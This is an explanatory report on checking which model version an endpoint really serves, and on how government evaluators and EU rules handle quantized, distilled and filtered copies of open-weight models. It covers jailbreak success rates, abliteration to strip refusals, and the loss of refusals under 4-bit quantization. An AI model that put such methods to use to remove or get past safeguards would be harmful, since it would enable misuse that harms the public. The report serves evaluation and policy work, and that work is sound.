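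A hash covers only the files that go into it, so two people's weight hashes can match even if one of them still has K2's old chat template. A quantized copy has a different hash from the original, and that hash doesn't show which model the copy came from. A hash also doesn't prove which model an endpoint runs, because a provider can give the correct hash while running a different file.

Secure hardware can help a customer check what a provider is running. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one, a process called remote attestation. If the attested software also checks the hash of the weights before loading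 them, the customer has evidence of which model, precision, template and settings produced the answer. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported this since the H100. Microsoft Azure rents machines that use it, and smaller companies such as Tinfoil and Phala sell access to open-weight models that run on such hardware.

The GPU calculates at close to normal speed, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. Disclosure may be a bigger drawback, because a customer can interpret the hash only if the provider publishes its serving software or lets someone they trust inspect it, and many providers compete on that software. Attestation also requires the customer to trust the chipmaker instead of the provider. In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers broke the protection of several processors of this kind, and a provider that owns its servers has that access.

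The remaining approach checks the calculation itself. In principle, a provider can attach a cryptographic proof that an answer came from particular weights, and anyone can verify it without trusting the provider or its hardware. Generating these proofs takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

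Recalculating a sample of the answers is far cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues' Token-DiFR compares an endpoint's tokens with those of a trusted copy, using the same random seed or temperature zero for both. The seed fixes the random choices, so if they are the same model, the two should agree on nearly every token, apart from small arithmetic differences. The checker gives the trusted copy the endpoint's text at each step, so one mismatch doesn't affect later ones. If plain 4-bit rounding changes the most probable token in at least 4 per cent of cases, as Almeida Felicio's figures imply, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 40 mismatches or more.

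This method gives strong evidence about the answers the auditor checks. However, the auditor needs a running copy of the model, and the provider must use the requested seed or temperature. *API-TAIL* cites two related schemes, SVIP and TOPLOC, which also depend on the provider's cooperation. All three come from research papers, and large commercial providers do not appear to offer them to ordinary customers.

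## How evaluators and rules deal with changed versions

Anyone who tests an open-weight model has to choose a precision, a host, a prompt and a set of filters, and each choice can change the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, sets out most of its choices in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

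### The version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that tests through Z.ai's endpoint or another provider's might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

The unquantized version of GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits per weight, but CAISI ran an FP8 (8-bit) copy because Z.ai "seems" to serve that version to its own users. CAISI based this on OpenRouter's listing for Z.ai's endpoint, which can show the number format but not whether Z.ai and CAISI rounded the weights in the same way.

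CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations for the context length, output limit, temperature, top-p, system prompt and handling of earlier reasoning, and set the model to reason for as long as possible. This avoided the wrong default settings that caused much of the variation between serving programs.

The mathematics tests also needed a prompt from Z.ai, which asks the model for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence rating. Without it, scores on the three tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of the tests with the prompt, but would have trailed on all three without it. V4 Pro apparently had no such help, because its scores match those CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 came out. CAISI does not explain whether the prompt improves the model's mathematics or only makes the final answer easier for the grader to find.

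The tested version therefore has the same precision as Z.ai's service but, like a private copy, has no filters. Few users will have exactly this combination. Someone who downloads a 4-bit file gets lower precision, and a Z.ai customer may have a filter that CAISI did not test.

### What the reproduction check covered

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, and on AIME 2026 to rule out configuration errors and check that rounding had not seriously harmed performance. It does not give Z.ai's scores or say how large a difference it would accept. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score was 91.4 per cent with a standard error of 2.0 points, so chance could move it by about four points either way. The check would expose a badly configured server but could miss a loss of one or two points.

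Neither test involves tools, while CAISI's software and cyber tests depend on them. The first vLLM deployment of Kimi K2 made only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's endpoint, yet a server with that fault could still answer multiple-choice questions correctly. This matters because CAISI and Z.ai disagree about how well GLM-5.2 does on agent tasks. Z.ai places its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in other languages.

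A serving fault probably doesn't explain that gap, since GLM-5.2 solved 75.3 per cent of the real programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which it could not have done with badly broken tool calls. A smaller fault could still have lowered its scores a little. SWE-Bench Verified would have been a better reproduction check for agent tasks, but CAISI's scores on it tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different prompts, agent software and token budgets. An evaluator using it as a check would have to copy the developer's whole setup.

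The reproduction covered capability but not refusals. Z.ai had published no safeguard results to reproduce, but CAISI could have compared the FP8 copy with the 16-bit one on its own tests. The difference is likely small, because FP8 changed refusals little in other models, though those models were far smaller. CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests would have been too few to settle whether FP8 changed refusals.

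### Different safeguards for different tests

CAISI changed the filters according to what it wanted to measure. In every test, it left in place the refusals trained into each model's weights.

| Kind of test | Closed US models | GLM-5.2 and other Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, including cyberattacks | Company's filters off | Weights with no added filter |
| Agent hijacking and refusals | Company's filters on, as for the public | Weights with no added filter |

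Turning the filters off for capability tests keeps blocked requests from hiding what the US models can do, while turning them on for safeguard tests shows what a member of the public would get. CAISI added no filter to GLM-5.2 for either kind of test because it wanted to match the setup of someone who hosts the model privately.

The safeguard comparison is therefore between a complete US service and a Chinese model's weights alone. That is fair for a company choosing between a US endpoint and a copy on its own servers, but less useful to a customer of Z.ai's endpoint, because Z.ai could add a filter. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek has the same limitation. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent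 for the US reference models. In DeepSeek's tests of the January R1, the company's filter stopped most unsafe answers to jailbreaks, so the rate in DeepSeek's app may be much lower.

GLM-5.2's own refusals depended on the form of the request. It refused most of the 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, including those with a public jailbreak, but none of the ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The trained refusals therefore did little to lower its capability score on such tasks.

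CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Anyone with the weights can also edit them to remove the refusals, a technique known as abliteration, and CAISI did not test copies altered this way. A few points' difference in refusals between FP8 and 16 bits hardly matters to a determined attacker, but it matters more to a business that relies on GLM-5.2's refusals when serving customers.

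### CAISI's other reports

CAISI has described its setup in more detail over time, but most of its descriptions still omit the numerical precision. The table shows what its publications disclose about each Chinese model.

| Publication | Models | Host | Precision | Developer scores reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 announcement | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
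| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, on cloud GPUs | Not stated | GPQA-Diamond |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, on cloud servers | FP8 | GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2026 |
| July 2026, with the UK | Kimi K3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

For the three DeepSeek models of 2025, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* fills one gap, reporting that CAISI ran the weights locally and did not use vendors' APIs. CAISI also tested R1 and R1-0528 separately, which turned out to be important because DeepSeek had served both under one name. The results appear in the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking by CAISI (2025):

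| Test | R1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 16.7% | 35.5% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4% | 44.6% |
| GPQA | 72.6% | 81.3% |

The update more than doubled R1's Cybench score, so a cyber assessment of the January model would have badly underestimated the cyber ability of the model that DeepSeek's customers were using by June. CAISI's GPQA scores are within about a point of the 71.5 and 81.0 that DeepSeek reported, which suggests that CAISI ran both versions correctly, at least for short questions.

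CAISI refers readers to its DeepSeek report for the methods it used on Kimi K2 Thinking. If it ran the released files unchanged, the model was in INT4, the format Moonshot trained it for and tested it in. CAISI found that K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. This result would have to come from the weights if CAISI ran the model on its own servers, but if it used Moonshot's service, a filter could have changed some of the answers.

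The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why an evaluator needs to rule out a serving fault. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, while DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. A fault in how CAISI ran the model could have caused that difference. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond check is evidence against a fault, and CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks, since its own set includes private tests and DeepSeek's does not. But V4 Pro did worse than DeepSeek's figures would suggest on three tests, and two of them, PortBench and a set of hacking challenges, depend on tool calls, which GPQA-Diamond doesn't check.

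### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

CAISI could not download Kimi K3 when it first tested the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published their joint results on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". It does not name the host or the precision.

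The limits on testing made the overall result less certain. The agencies based their estimate of K3's cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models draw on several benchmarks. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agencies also ran K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the attack once.

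CAISI reported GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint assessment two weeks later reported 24 per cent. The gap is almost three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but neither report mentions the difference. The agencies may have used different hosts, agent programs or scoring rules. K3's score of 32 per cent is higher than either figure, but a gap of two or three points between models in separate reports would be hard to interpret.

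K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, and this result should carry over to the downloaded model more easily than the capability scores. A filter can only block answers that the model would otherwise give, so if K3 attempted these tasks behind a filter, the downloaded model should attempt them at least as readily. A refusal would not carry over as easily, because it might have come from a filter that is not part of the weights Moonshot published.

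Moonshot has since released them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies last updated their assessment on 12 August, and it still relies on the limited set of tests.

### How UK AISI and benchmarking companies choose a host

UK AISI planned to retest K3 once the weights were public, on the same basis as the models in its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). That study covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its only information about hosting is in a footnote on costs, where UK AISI states that it did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models. The models could have run on UK AISI's servers or another company's, at any precision.

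The study concludes that the two models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. The longer estimate comes from "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI cautions that it can't tell from the record of steps whether a model lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long task. A hosting fault could also explain the stall, since tool-call errors can accumulate over an attack that uses up to 100 million tokens. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open-weight models because it did not tune prompts or agent software for them.

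Artificial Analysis gives more detail about endpoints than these government reports do, because it lists each provider's endpoint separately and labels the precision of some. A score for the whole model must still come from one endpoint or an average of several.

### The EU rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, sometimes lets developers reuse an earlier safety assessment for another model. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

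The code's definition of a model covers all its versions, including those with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment must consider the versions that together create the risk, including:

- the most advanced versions;
- the same versions with few or no safeguards;
- the versions in wide use.

An FP8 copy that a developer serves to most of its customers is in wide use, so the developer can't ignore that copy just because it tested the 16-bit one. The definition is less clear about copies made by others, such as a popular GGUF file on Hugging Face.

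The reuse rule starts from a "safe reference model". This can be a model that has been through the code's full assessment and whose risks the developer found acceptable. It can also be any model released before the code, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer can therefore use a reference model that nobody has assessed under the code. For a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, another model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

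1. The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the risk to occur.
2. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

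A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker calls the notion of safer models "a pretty broad ranging clause".

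Most quantized and distilled versions can easily meet the benchmark condition, because compression tends to lower capability scores, as it did for all six of R1's distilled models. Taken literally, the condition is harder for an exact copy to meet, because an identical model has about an even chance of scoring above the reference on any one benchmark. Over five benchmarks, the chance of at least one higher score is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent. The code allows developers to disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, but gives no number for "negligible". It also calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error.

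The rule covers safeguards only through its condition on known differences, and it doesn't require a test of refusals. The difference would be known for R1's distilled models, since DeepSeek left out the training stage that rewarded harmless responses. A developer might know of no difference in a quantized copy only because it never checked. The models in Kadadekar's "hidden dangers" study are far too small to fall under this chapter, but a larger model that kept its scores and lost its refusals in the same way would meet the benchmark condition. A regulator could argue that published research now makes the loss of refusals foreseeable, at least for aggressive 4-bit rounding.

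Some developers may adopt the rule in their own safety policies. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for these policies with a separate section on "similarly safe or safer models". METR cautions that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal policy.

### Who has to test a version made by someone else

The code binds only the companies that sign it. Whether anyone else has duties under the AI Act depends on who changed the model and how much. The main source is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain when a company counts as a model's "provider", the party that must document it and, for the most advanced models, assess its risks. (In this context, a provider is the company that puts a model on the market, and not necessarily one that hosts it.)

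The original developer stays responsible for everything it does to the model after the first large training run. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, later training by the same company is always part of the same model's lifecycle. Under this approach V3, R1 and R1-0528 would probably all be one model, since DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base. This prevents a developer from escaping its duties by renaming an update, but it also means that Cybench scores can double between versions that the law treats as the same model.

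A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it makes a significant change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume this when

compute used for the modification > ⅓ · compute used to train the original model

If the company modifying a model can't be expected to know how much computation was used to train the original, it uses a fixed threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this is a third of 10²³ calculations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the threshold for an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on the full duties for such models, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published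 ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

Almost none of the changed versions in common use would cross this line. A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. DeepSeek's distillation set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, so one pass through it with the 70-billion-parameter Llama student took

6 × 70 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ calculations

That is about 5 per cent of the lower fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10²², and the threshold would be higher if based on Meta's actual training compute. Even so, that amount of training weakened Llama's safeguards on several tests. The comparison is only an illustration, because DeepSeek made these models before the EU rules took effect. Quantization takes far less compute. Almeida Felicio's GPTQ and AWQ copies used only about 66,000 tokens of sample text, and a company that hosts unchanged weights uses no training compute.

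| Version | Who made it | Effect of the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | Original developer | Same model, and the developer stays responsible |
| Llama distilled from R1 | Another developer | Modifier stays below the one-third threshold |
| A 4-bit GGUF file | An uploader | Far below the threshold |
| Unchanged weights on another endpoint | A hosting company | No modification of the model |
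| A systemic-risk model retrained with over a third of its compute | Another developer | Modifier takes on all systemic-risk duties |

The compute threshold creates a presumption, but the test is still whether the change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission wants this judged case by case and expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. Removing the refusals from a very dangerous model could in principle count as a significant change in systemic risk, even if it took very little compute. But most people who upload a quantized file have no reason to think they have to test its safeguards, and the Commission's FAQ describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

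Companies that build products on a changed model may have separate duties. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's model and sells the result under its own brand. In this example, the company counts as the provider of an AI system and has no extra duties for the model itself. What it must test then depends on how people will use the product. If an ordinary chatbot runs on a third party's 4-bit copy, quite possibly nobody has a duty under the model rules to check whether that copy still refuses what the original refused.

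The original developer's risk assessment must anticipate some of the changes others make to a model. Companies that sign the code must test their safeguards against attacks, including fine-tuning, and must treat the ease of removing safeguards as a possible source of risk. They must also tell those who modify the model how to report serious incidents. These duties cover what could happen to a model in general and don't require the developer to test each copy that others publish.

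### Reusing a result or testing again

One reason to reuse evaluation results is that a model can have many versions. More than 15 providers offer Kimi K3 on OpenRouter alone, and one uploader published eight quantized files of K2 Thinking. Designing a test for a new risk also takes skilled people a long time. Under the EU code, 20 business days or more is a suitable period for most evaluations of systemic risk. If outside experts had to repeat that work for every endpoint and file, the list of versions would change before they finished.

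Rerunning an existing test is far cheaper than designing it. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at "The Last Ones" costs $46 in tokens with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, and ten at each of 15 providers about $6,900. Refusal tests cost less. Showing that two versions with refusal rates of 90 per cent are within two points of each other takes 3,900 prompts per version. At 2,000 tokens per response and V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, the responses cost about $27 per version. Grading them and checking the doubtful ones by hand would probably cost more than generating them.

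The case for reusing evaluation results is strongest for high-precision copies, because controlled tests of FP8 copies found little change in capability or refusals. So it was reasonable for CAISI to run GLM-5.2 in FP8 and check two scores instead of repeating every test at 16 bits. The same reasoning doesn't extend to 4-bit copies of ordinary models or to distilled models.

Whether a flagship's score can be reused for its quantized copies also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A government that wants to know how dangerous a model could become needs an upper estimate, and the flagship's capability score usually provides one. If a copy is worse at hacking, the government has overestimated the danger, which is the safer mistake. Reusing the score is riskier for a customer who relies on it to judge programming ability, because the copy may be worse than the flagship.

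R1's scores are a reasonable upper estimate for the models distilled from it, on skills they learned from R1. The scores of the Llama model that DeepSeek started from are too low for this purpose, since distillation made Llama better at social engineering. The teacher model's score is an upper estimate only if the evaluators drew out its full ability, and UK AISI says its own testing probably fell slightly short of that.

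The flagship's safeguard results usually overstate the safeguards of changed versions. Quantization, distillation and the loss of a filter can all lower the refusal rate, and none of CAISI's routine checks would reveal the drop. A refusal test costs tens of dollars in tokens and the flagship's prompts already exist, so there is little reason to skip it for any version the public will use. The main obstacle is access to the prompts. CAISI keeps its cyber and biology requests private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents a hosting company from running the same test on its own endpoint. The company would instead need to run a public set of prompts on both the flagship and its own version.
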